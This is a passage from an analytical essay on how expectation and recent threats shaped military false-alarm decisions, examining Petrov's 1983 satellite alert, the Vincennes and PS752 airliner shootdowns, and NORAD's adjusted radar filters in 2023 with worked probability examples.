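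Petrov's other reasons were not equally strong. The system's newness was a good reason for doubt because nobody had much experience of how often it failed. If it raised false alarms ten times as often as the illustrative sensor, the probability that an alert meant a real attack would fall from about 2% to about 0.2%.

The monitor operators' silence was also evidence of a false alarm, but its strength depends on how reliably they could see a real launch in that light. If they would have missed half of real launches, their silence only halved the probability of a real launch, from about 2% to 1%. They may also have been looking at data from the same satellite. If so, their silence was evidence that the computer had misread the data, but it could not have shown whether the satellite had missed a launch.

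When Petrov made his decision, the lack of radar detections was almost no evidence against an attack, because the radars would not yet have detected missiles even if they were on their way. It became evidence only later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellite alert, and that they showed nothing unusual. Petrov's remark to the Associated Press makes more sense as a reason to wait than as a reason to disbelieve the alert. He trusted radar more than the satellites, and he knew it was too early for radar to confirm an attack or rule one out.

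Petrov's suspicion of an alert that had passed every check is harder to judge. It was reasonable if real launches usually failed a few checks, which he could have known from watching American tests. Otherwise, a perfect score was no reason for doubt. But if the checks all used the same infrared data, a perfect score was weaker evidence of an attack than it looked, because a reflection bright enough to pass one check could probably pass many.

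Petrov also had a gut feeling that the alert was false. Such a feeling can carry real information, because someone who has watched many real launches may recognise that a display looks wrong before being able to explain why. It would be a much poorer guide if it came only from a wish to avoid war. Petrov told GBH that the people across the ocean were like him and probably didn't want war, which was an opinion about how likely an attack was before the alert rather than about the satellite. In his interviews, he did not separate that opinion from his judgment of the warning itself.

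### Reporting a false alarm at even odds

The 2% in this example is much lower than the chance Petrov said he gave to an attack. He told the BBC, the Associated Press and TIME that it had been about 50-50, and said in the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure of his report. If the number of missiles had cut the odds fifty-fold, he would have needed to start at odds of 50 to 1 in favour of an attack, or 98%, to end up at 50-50. More likely, he gave the mismatch less weight, or used "50-50" to mean that he did not know.

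Taken literally, the figure means that Petrov reported the alert as false while thinking it was as likely as not to be true. Such a report can still be sensible if wrongly confirming an attack would do more harm than wrongly denying one. A wrong confirmation might have helped to start a nuclear war, while a wrong denial would have left leaders some minutes less to prepare. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

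Petrov's two remarks from 2015 therefore matter more than they first appear to. If he did think about being responsible for a world war, his report reflected a high threshold for reporting an attack as well as doubt about the satellite. If he thought only about whether the computer was reliable, as he told the Associated Press, it is difficult to see how he reached a definite answer from even odds.

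Petrov sounded more certain to his superiors than he was. According to the Sun Journal, he reported the false alarm in a firm voice. A superior who took that firmness at face value would have underestimated the chance of an attack. Petrov would have informed them better if he had said that the alert looked wrong but that he could not rule out an attack, though this might have given frightened people less reason to hold back.

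### What the same reasoning could have missed

Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had begun an attack with only a few missiles. A decapitating strike, aimed at a country's leaders and their communications, might need only a handful of warheads. If Soviet planners had thought that one attack in ten would begin this way, rather than one in a hundred, a report of five missiles would have been only five times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. The report's small size would then have lowered the probability of an attack from 49% to 16%, which is still too high to dismiss. An enemy who learned that warning officers ignored small attacks would also have had a reason to launch one.

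Russian officers did take very small attacks seriously in other circumstances. Discussing the 1995 Norwegian rocket in an interview for Frontline's *russian roulette*, Blair said the Russian military always treated an unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea as serious, because American submarines sometimes patrolled there.

Five missiles from Montana would have been a poor way to kill the Soviet leadership. They would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and satellites built to detect them would have seen them rise. Submarines could have fired from much closer, and Oko could not see launches from their patrol areas, as Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. Petrov's point that the launches appeared to come from a single position therefore strengthened his case. The possibility of a small strike on the leadership is a good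 objection to a general rule that small attacks are false, but a weaker one to his judgement of this alert.

Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union built its warning system to detect a massive attack and did not expect it to deal with a small one. Soviet planners were apparently confident that enough weapons would survive a small attack for them to retaliate. On that view, overlooking five missiles would have been terrible for the people beneath them, but the Soviet Union could still have retaliated. The exception is a decapitating strike, which could leave nobody to order the launch of the surviving missiles.

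The weight the mismatch deserved also depended on whether Soviet training was right about American plans, which Petrov could not check independently. He told Libak that officers like him learned to read English but not to speak it, so that they could not talk to Westerners, and that they could not judge for themselves whether the Americans would attack. The doctrine that helped him reject this alert came from the same military that had taught him an American attack was quite possible.

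### Whether his report was decisive

Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war because he was the officer responsible for judging the satellite alert, at a time when Soviet leaders feared an attack and would have had only minutes to decide. He told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported the attack as real. Blair, who believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning, told the South China Morning Post that the incident was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war.

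Several Russian specialists disagree. Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". The alert went automatically to higher command centres, and several levels of officers stood between Petrov and the leadership. Even if all those officers had believed the alert, Podvig says, leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The leaders would have ordered a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

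Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who specialised in Russian nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that leaders would have waited for the radars. Another retired general, Vasily Lata, gave the PIR Center a different reason, saying that the satellites were still being tested in September 1983 and that the military had not yet connected them to the system for controlling its forces.

These objections support the same conclusion but are not fully consistent. Russia Matters reports that the satellites' alerts went automatically to the General Staff, which is odd if the satellites were outside the control system. Dvorkin says leaders would have waited for radar confirmation, while Podvig says they would have waited for explosions. The retired generals also had an interest in describing the Soviet system as safe. Podvig has less reason to defend it, and he still praises Petrov for showing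 "courage and guts" in contradicting a computer the military was very proud of.

Waiting for radar would have protected against this false alarm only if leaders insisted on a positive detection. Podvig's 2003 article describes gaps in radar coverage to the north and north-west, so a lack of radar detections could not have ruled out five incoming missiles. Leaders who had already heard the duty officer confirm an attack might have found the lack of detections less reassuring than Dvorkin suggests.

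Soviet planners also expected any nuclear war to follow a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days, in which they could raise the readiness of their forces. September 1983 was politically tense, but leaders had not ordered preparations for war. If they had, the command system might have treated a satellite alert differently, and Podvig's description of several slow, deliberate steps might be a less reliable guide to what would have happened.

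The case that Petrov alone prevented a launch is weak. For him to have done so, every officer above him would have had to accept a new system's report of a five-missile attack, and the leadership would have had to fire without a second source of evidence. It is easier to defend the claim that he made escalation less likely by calling the alert false within minutes. If he had confirmed the attack, commanders might have issued the preliminary command or raised the readiness of their forces, and the Americans might have noticed and responded in kind.

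It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov himself. In 2004 he told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently, because nobody else in the country had been in his position. By 2013 he was more certain, telling the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues had learned to obey orders, and that any of them would have passed on the alert as real. If Podvig is right about the levels above them, somebody further up would probably have caught the mistake, but would have had less time to do it.

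## Scenario fulfillment aboard USS Vincennes

Unlike Petrov, who also faced a false alarm at a tense time, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes believed theirs. On 3 July 1988, during a tense week in the Persian Gulf, they mistook an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai for a fighter diving at their ship and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had been climbing the whole time, and the ship's computers had recorded the climb.

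Most of what is known comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Drawing on advice from Navy medical experts, Fogarty suggested that a crew member may have shown "scenario fulfillment", an extreme form of expectation bias in which a person unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit a story he already believes. There are several competing explanations.

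### What the crew had reason to expect

The US Navy was in the Gulf to protect tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Stark's crew had tracked the aircraft but never fired at it. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed Stark among the influences on Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes. The investigators recorded sixteen reasons Rogers gave for firing, and Stark was not among them, so it probably influenced him, but that is an inference.

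More recent warnings concerned Iran. On 18 April 1988 US and Iranian forces fought in the same waters, and Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the military shares with airlines. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there, and F-14s flew a patrol on each of the eight days before the shootdown. Intelligence officers also warned that Iran might attack in an unusual way over the 4 July weekend.

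These warnings were weaker evidence than they sounded. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that American and Muslim holidays "inevitably" brought reports of a planned Iranian operation. Because such reports came before every holiday, another one should hardly have changed estimates of the likelihood of an attack. The message about the F-14s described a greater threat to allied aircraft, not to ships. Iran was not known to have used F-14s for bombing, although officers thought it might have adapted them to do so.

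Standing orders told crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so they started with a strong presumption that an aircraft was hostile before anyone had looked at what it was doing. Recent experience seemed to support this presumption. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

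But those figures count only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. At Bandar Abbas, airliners were due to leave at six different times on 3 July. F-14s flew about one patrol a day from there, and F-4s had flown about two a day in early June. By these counts, a departure from the airfield on an ordinary day was about twice as likely to be an airliner as a fighter patrol.

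Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:17 a.m. Iranian time, 27 minutes late. By then Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Iranian fighters had flown during the April battle, and six of the eight recent F-14 patrols had begun between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m. It was therefore reasonable for the crew to think a fighter was more likely than an airliner. Rochlin, who puts the delay at 18 minutes, argues that the delay seems to have decided the passengers' fate, because the plane appeared on the ship's radar just after the shooting had started.

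### How the airliner became an F-14

When the track appeared, the sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable. It listed Flight 655 at 9:50, which did not match a plane that had just taken off. In *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, Cox (2018) adds that the room was dark and the time zones were confusing.

He also checked the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, which can come in several numbered modes. Mode II is military, while both airliners and military aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, and Airbus, which built the plane, had never delivered an aircraft that could send Mode II.

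The sailor's equipment accepted replies only from a small area called the range gate. Selecting an aircraft placed the gate over it, but the gate then stayed there unless he moved it. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and the equipment picked up a Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The code was 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large display.

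The equipment did show a military code, and the sailor attached it to the wrong aircraft, so the error up to this point did not require anyone to distort the data. A gate left over a military airfield will return a military code about as often whether the last plane to leave was a fighter or an airliner, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The crew treated the code as a near-certain identification because they did not know where it had come from.

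Expectation had more influence on how the crew handled contrary evidence. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and received only Mode III. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, but nobody pursued it. The plane was also inside its airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide, but the display showed the airway as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the plane was three or four miles off the centre.

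Orders warned that a suicide attack, the most serious threat, would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment, which made it difficult for any aircraft to appear harmless. Crowe later reasoned similarly that an attacker might disguise itself by sending a civilian code or flying in an airway. If so, civilian behaviour is weak evidence that an aircraft is an airliner. But a disguised attacker would also try to fly down the middle of the airway, so straying from the centre should not have counted as a sign of attack. Rogers treated it as one, while the civilian code and the airway itself did little to reassure him.

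### Reports of a dive

For several minutes the crew read the aircraft's altitude correctly. In recorded radio warnings, they gave it as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 10,000 feet at 10:22, matching the ship's computers. One of the 7,000-foot warnings was addressed to an "Iranian fighter", so the operators believed they were watching a fighter and still saw that it was climbing.

Department of Defense investigators found that the altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was some 15 miles away and the coordinator began to report that it was descending. He repeated his warnings in every gap on the voice circuit, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air defence relayed the descent as fact without checking the true altitude on the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't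 mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile struck 38 seconds later, with the airliner at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. He believed the coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and then fitted the evidence to that belief. There is good evidence of the stress, some of which does not depend on memory. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots with a jammed gun, and loose equipment was falling from the desks. The computers recorded one operator pressing the same button more than twenty times while he waited for the officer coordinating air defence to authorise the missile radar, but that officer kept pressing the wrong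 keys.

The distortion is harder to establish. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a Navy medical team's draft that Rogers had published in his book. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, had all made the same perceptual error. Roberts treats this team as the one that had advised Fogarty. But it left the ship on 7 August, after Fogarty had signed his report on 28 July, so the draft may reflect a later visit or different doctors.

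Their objection would be strong if the five had each read the altitude independently, but Crowe doubted that they had. The five shared a voice circuit, and one of those who described a drop in altitude worked at a console with no altitude display, so he must have been repeating what he had heard. All five could have been remembering one person's mistake, so their accounts together may be little stronger as evidence than a single account.

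### Other explanations for the descent

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared eighteen altitudes that crew members recalled with the ones the ship had recorded. A selection shows how they diverged:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitudes recalled by crew members (feet) |
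|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 and 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000, 7,800 and 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |
| 8 (missile strike) | 13,500 | 6,000 to 7,000 |

The early errors go in both directions. From 15 miles inwards, nearly every recollection is too low.

Fogarty considered it entirely possible that the coordinator called out only the range and listeners took it for altitude, or that he swapped the two numbers on his display. The figures were easy to confuse because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. After that, the range fell while the altitude rose. Someone who heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" as thousands of feet would have thought the plane was losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent the coordinator reported. The coordinator also remembered the plane being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This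 explanation fits his reports very well, but it does not account for the 7,800 feet that other people remembered at 10 and 15 miles.

Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate Sides, which shared data with Vincennes by radio link, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The cruiser's combat system matched the two tracks and kept 4131, without alerting the operators to the change. By coincidence, another American ship had also given the number 4474 to a US Navy attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. The British destroyer Manchester joined the data link at 10:21 and brought the jet's track into the cruiser's system.

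According to Rogers, when the airliner was 20 miles away he asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the old number and told him that the aircraft was descending at about 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The recordings give this account some support. At 10:22 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and that aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385.

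Fogarty concluded that no data-link mix-up had occurred, but he based this on finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone could still have looked up the old number, 4474. The timing is a bigger problem for that explanation. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, by about 10:23:40 at the latest. By the investigators' reckoning, the coordinator began reporting a descent just after that, when looking up 4474 would no longer have brought up the wrong aircraft. The old number could have suggested a dive, and it could account for the remembered speed, but it does not explain why the reports continued.

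Later writers differ widely in how confidently they state the theory. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, left the matter open. A later paper, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. Cox presents the swap as fact but cites no new recording or witness. The account of the question and the answer still comes from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in blaming the equipment.

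**Memories formed after the strike.** The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell to the sea. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this altitude and placed it before the strike. At least three others gave the same figure. One crew member recalled hearing it after the missiles were fired, and it appeared in the ship's report later that day. Interviews began only on 6 July, so the crew had three days to settle on a common account. Fogarty believed these people were sincere, but a descending aircraft also justified the shot, which would have made the memory easier to keep.

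Roberts notes that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can check when the reports of a descent began. The coordinator remembered making the first report when the aircraft was 11 miles away. The recorded positions show it 12 miles away at 10:24:00 and closing at a little over six miles a minute, so it would have reached 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. But the investigators placed the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. If the coordinator remembered the distance correctly, his reports came too late to affect the decision. However, Rogers and his adviser testified that they had heard of the descent before firing.

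These explanations can all be partly right. Confusing range with altitude best explains what the coordinator said, the old track number explains the remembered speed, and the falling wreckage explains the 7,800 feet. Dotterway preferred a single cause, a second aircraft. She sorted the recollections by whether they matched the recording and found that the ones that didn't match described a descent. That would be true whatever caused the errors, so it is weak evidence for a second aircraft.

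### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. The crew of Sides recalled the plane climbing to about 11,000 feet. Two crew members recognised it as a regular passenger flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them. An observer described growing excitement in the room and people yelling that it was a commercial aircraft.

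Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, decided that the plane was no threat. According to Cox, he judged it to be an airliner but did not broadcast this because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had a better picture. The Department of Defense report gives somewhat different reasons for his decision: the plane would not pass close to Sides, F-14s posed little danger to ships, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and similar flights had been harmless. A captain could accept most of these and still believe that the plane was an F-14. The U.S. Naval Institute describes Carlson as understanding what had happened only as the wreckage came down. His crew's identification of the plane as an airliner is therefore better documented than his own.

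Carlson's crew could see the climb and the civilian code from a less advanced ship. The general tension in the Gulf was therefore not enough to cause the misreading, because both crews had received the same warnings and worked under the same rule about Iranian tracks. Carlson's crew had also heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14.

But the two crews faced different situations. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was flying past it, not towards it. The operators on Sides had not picked up a military code. They also did not have to decide whether to fire, which left them freer to doubt. Any of these differences could explain why they read the aircraft correctly, and comparing only two ships cannot show which one mattered.

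### Whether the errors changed the decision

Crowe thought the errors had probably made no difference. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, he argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A climbing plane could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Rogers was under fire, the aircraft was flying straight at him and ignoring his warnings, and he had less than five minutes. Crowe considered it unlikely that the altitude alone would have been decisive.

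If he was right, tension acted mainly through a low threshold for firing and the rule that the aircraft be treated as an enemy until someone proved otherwise. The distorted reading, though striking, would then not have caused the shootdown.

General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, disagreed about the altitude, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system, and called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

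Crist has the better argument. Every flight from Bandar Abbas received the "assumed enemy" label, several airliners left on a typical day, and US ships did not shoot them down, so the label cannot have been enough to make a crew fire. Rogers was also evidently still open to evidence, because he had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles and then held back when the aircraft was giving off no radar signals.

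The altitude report could have greatly changed Rogers's estimate of the chance of an attack. As an invented example, suppose he thought an attack and an airliner equally likely before he heard it. Suppose also that 98% of departing airliners but only 20% of attackers would be climbing at that point, with the rest descending. A correct report of a climb would have lowered the chance of an attack from 50% to 17%, while the false report of a descent would have raised it to 98%. Altitude would have been unimportant only if attackers were about as likely to climb as airliners were, or if Rogers had already made up his mind.

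If the coordinator reported a descent because he expected an attack, Rogers also counted the same evidence twice. The F-14s, the holiday warning and the battle outside had already given Rogers reason to expect an attack, and the reported altitude would have been a product of those same cues.

### What the term explains

In October 1988 five psychologists testified to a House of Representatives committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. One of them, Richard Nisbett, spoke about expectancy bias (also called expectation bias). The group concluded that predictable failures of human judgement under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. Roberts points out that they were working from the published report and its endorsements. Fogarty had written that distortion "may" have played a role. A few months later the psychologists presented this possibility as a finding,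 which helped to justify a Navy research programme on decisions under stress. Their testimony gave good reasons to think such an error could happen, but no new evidence that it had happened on Vincennes.

Scenario fulfillment is most useful for explaining why nobody corrected the mistake. A report of a diving fighter fitted what the senior officers already believed, so the adviser saw no reason to check his console. A suggestion that the plane was an airliner did not fit, and it was acknowledged only with a raised hand. If the coordinator had reported that the supposed F-14 was climbing away at an airliner's speed, somebody might well have asked him to check.

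Scenario fulfillment explains much less about the false altitude itself. It does not establish whether the coordinator misread the number, read it correctly but misstated it, or was misheard, or whether several people remembered it wrongly. It also does not explain the timing, because the crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 for more than three minutes while reporting its altitude correctly. The timing may be due to the pressure of the last half-minute, but it may also be due to the range and altitude having just become almost the same number.

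The distinction has practical consequences. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted the large display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Both changes would help a crew whether or not anyone had unconsciously distorted the data.

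## How a recent attack or threat warning resets a crew's threshold

The Vincennes crew had several reasons to expect an attack, and nobody could separate their effects. In three later cases, one recent event dominated. In Tehran in January 2020, commanders warned a missile crew of incoming American cruise missiles. In North America in February 2023, officers changed their radar settings after a Chinese balloon had crossed the continent. In the Red Sea in December 2024, a US cruiser's crew fired at friendly jets after hours of real attacks.

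### A cruise-missile warning in Tehran

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by US forces. Iranian commanders expected the United States to retaliate and had moved mobile missile batteries around Tehran and ordered the highest readiness level, but they left the city's airspace open. At 6:12 a.m. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's main international airport. A battery west of the city shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

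General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who headed the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said afterwards that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and had warned every unit. The United States launched none at Iran that night, so if his account is right, these detections were false alarms. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic study that drew on classified intelligence, concludes that Iran was tracking several targets and could not tell airliners from threats. Some of the reported cruise missiles may therefore have been airliners. If so, the operator expected an attack partly because other people had mistaken airliners for missiles before he did.

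The battery was a Russian-made SA-15, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Iran's final report said that the crew had moved it 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and failed to realign it with north, so every bearing on the display was wrong by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report, *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation*, puts the error at 107 degrees. It records that the operator saw a target at a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west, on a course of 52 degrees, roughly north-east. The target therefore seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq, as an American missile might. Subtracting 107 degrees from each figure puts the aircraft to the south-east, flying north-west, which matches PS752's actual position and course.

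The wrong bearing could have made an airliner look like a missile only to an operator who already thought a missile fairly likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the warnings had led the operator to put the odds that a new target was a missile at 1 to 20, and that 90% of missiles but only 5% of airliners would appear to come from Iraq. The false bearing then multiplies the odds by 18, raising the chance of a missile from about 5% to 47%. If the display had correctly shown the target coming from the airport, where perhaps 90% of airliners and 2% of missiles would appear, the chance would have fallen to about 0.1%. Without the warnings, at starting odds of one in a million, even the false bearing would have left the chance at about 0.002%.

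The misalignment gave the operator the wrong direction for a target but did not affect its speed or climb readings, and PS752 was climbing normally. Experts the Canadian team consulted thought he might have fixated on the sector he had orders to watch, which his display wrongly showed as facing Iraq, and overlooked signs of an airliner taking off. Rappler reported in July 2020 that Iran's civil aviation authority also thought he could have recognised an airliner despite the wrong bearing.

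It is less clear how easily he could have done so. The Canadian team could not establish how precisely this SA-15 displayed altitude, and such displays typically show an unidentified object as a plain icon. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets may query aircraft on a frequency band that airliners do not answer. If this one did, the lack of a reply was not evidence that the target was hostile. The vehicle's camera might have picked up the plane's flashing lights, but it was dark, and glare near the horizon could have hidden them. However, the Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have trained others on the system, which would make inexperience a weaker explanation.

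Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but Iran's timeline shows 43 seconds between his detecting the target and firing the first missile. That was still not long, because a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cross the SA-15's maximum range of 16 kilometres in about 64 seconds. Attackers also usually strike such batteries first, so the crew had reason to fear for their lives if they waited.

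According to Iran, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre 23 seconds after detecting it. He needed the centre's permission to fire, but his message did not get through, and twenty seconds later he fired anyway. He fired again thirty seconds after that, after seeing the target continue on its path. An airliner would also have continued on its path, so he could conclude only that the first missile had not brought the target down.

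Hajizadeh suggested that either jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought heavy traffic from a force on high alert was more likely. If so, the order that led the operator to expect an attack also overloaded the channel through which he could have learned that the target was an airliner. He may also have taken the silence as a sign that the attack had begun, as NORAD reportedly did with lost sensors, but no published evidence shows how he interpreted it.

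Iran and Canada agree on much of the sequence but disagree about what it means:

| Point | Iran's final report | Global Affairs Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bearing | The crew introduced it during the 100-metre move | Likely, but so short a move should not normally require realignment |
| Radar before the flight | On standby until 6:07 a.m. | Probably operating for about six hours |
| Lost message | The operator tried to call and failed | No confirmation that he tried |
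| Firing without permission | The operator broke procedure | Nothing contradicts this |
| Main failure | The operator's errors | Commanders who missed the misalignment and kept the airspace open |

The dispute over the standby period matters most for judging the role of expectation. Four airliners left the airport on similar paths between 4:54 a.m. and PS752's departure. If the radar was on, each would have seemed to come from Iraq, yet the operator did not fire at any of them. That would suggest the warnings and the false bearing were not enough by themselves to make him fire, and the failed call would be the obvious difference. If Iran is right, the display had been live for about seven minutes and PS752 was the first departure he saw on it, so a fresh warning and a false bearing could explain most of what happened.

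Canada doubts Iran's account because a crew on the highest alert would hardly have left its radar idle for over an hour. That is persuasive, but it is inferred from how crews normally behave rather than from a record of what this one did. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the Iranian scenario plausible but notes that Iran had supplied no evidence for it. Both governments also had interests in the outcome. Iran's report excluded the decisions of senior officers and concentrated on one soldier, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations.

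Neither Iran nor Canada explained the shootdown of PS752 mainly by the crew's expectation of an attack. Iran blamed an "unanticipated error in threat identifications", as quoted by Aviation Safety Network. Canada replied that commanders should have anticipated the error, since they had put nervous crews beside a working airport. Thirty airliners had landed or taken off there since midnight, about one every twelve minutes, but Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentification as low. Its only safeguard for departing flights was to require military clearance before take-off. PS752 had that clearance, but there is no evidence that anyone told the battery.

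### Looser radar filters after the Chinese balloon

The Iranian operator's expectations could affect only how he judged the targets on his screen, but in 2023 a recent threat changed which objects appeared on screen.

US fighters shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. They then shot down three smaller objects on consecutive days, over northern Alaska on 10 February, the Yukon on 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February. At a briefing that last evening, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said he believed that the command had never before fired on an object in American airspace in its almost 65 years (Pentagon, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023).

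VanHerck gave part of the explanation. Radar picks up birds and weather as well as aircraft, so engineers keep the display readable with a velocity gate, a filter that discards anything moving more slowly than a chosen speed. Bombers and cruise missiles are fast enough to pass the filter, but a balloon drifts with the wind, so the filter can discard it along with the birds. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some of its gates to detect smaller and slower objects.

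NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that lowering the gate risks more false contacts, possibly from windblown dust or birds. The officer also thought the change had probably made it possible to detect the later objects.

Detections and false alarms rise together because speed cannot distinguish a spy balloon from a weather balloon or many other drifting objects. Suppose 200 slow objects, one of them a spy balloon, pass through a radar's coverage in a week. A strict gate that lets through 1% of slow objects gives the crew two contacts a week and a 1% chance of seeing the spy balloon. A looser gate that lets through half of them raises that chance to 50%, but gives the crew a hundred contacts. At either setting, only one contact in 200 is the spy balloon, on average. In signal detection theory, this change counts as moving the criterion,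 which NORAD did through the radar's software rather than through operators' judgment.

VanHerck also said that the adjustments had improved how NORAD categorised tracks, which would mean better sensitivity too. This is possible because radars can filter by altitude as well as speed, and a slow object at an airliner's height is less likely to be a bird. He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from distinguishing objects better rather than simply showing more of them.

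A looser filter can make a threat appear to be growing when nothing in the sky has changed. If the crew in the example went from two contacts a week to a hundred, they might conclude that somebody was sending more balloons. They would then be counting the first balloon twice, once as the reason for looking harder and again through the extra objects they found by doing so. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense who briefed alongside VanHerck, avoided this mistake by saying that closer scrutiny might at least partly explain the increase. She also said that companies and research organisations flew harmless objects at the same heights. VanHerck added that people were on heightened alert for such objects. Because the looser filter and the heightened alert came in the same week, nobody can separate their effects.

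The filter explains why NORAD saw the objects, but it is less helpful in explaining why pilots shot them down. VanHerck could order fire on his own authority if an object committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into a position to attack. These objects did neither, and he judged that none was a military threat, so the decision went to political leaders. Dalton said that President Joe Biden had wanted to act out of an abundance of caution. Officials said the objects might still be spying on military sites or might collide with airliners.

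The officials openly chose a low decision threshold. Their reasoning is easier to defend than the Iranian operator's because nobody had to believe that an attack was under way, and shooting down a small uncrewed object does little harm if the area below is clear. Even so, the threshold seems to have dropped quickly. A reporter pointed out that the military had let the Chinese balloon, which it knew was spying, fly on until it was over the ocean, yet was shooting down unknown objects faster and faster. Dalton replied that the large balloon had flown too high to endanger airliners and that its payload, the size of three school buses, had made it dangerous to drop on land.

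Her answer explains the difference between the large balloon and the small objects, but not why NORAD had apparently never shot at a small object before. VanHerck said that fighters had chased unexplained radar tracks for years without finding anything, and that some had probably been birds or weather. Better tracking may account for part of the change, because pilots have to find an object before they can shoot it down. The rest probably came from the attention that one real spy balloon had drawn to the slow objects that came after it.

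The radar data were still poor. On 11 February NORAD picked up a contact approaching Montana and sent F-15s to investigate. The pilots found nothing before dark, the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, though he had not confirmed this. Pilots shot that one down over Lake Huron. Pilots had struggled to describe any of the objects because they were flying very fast past something small and almost stationary.

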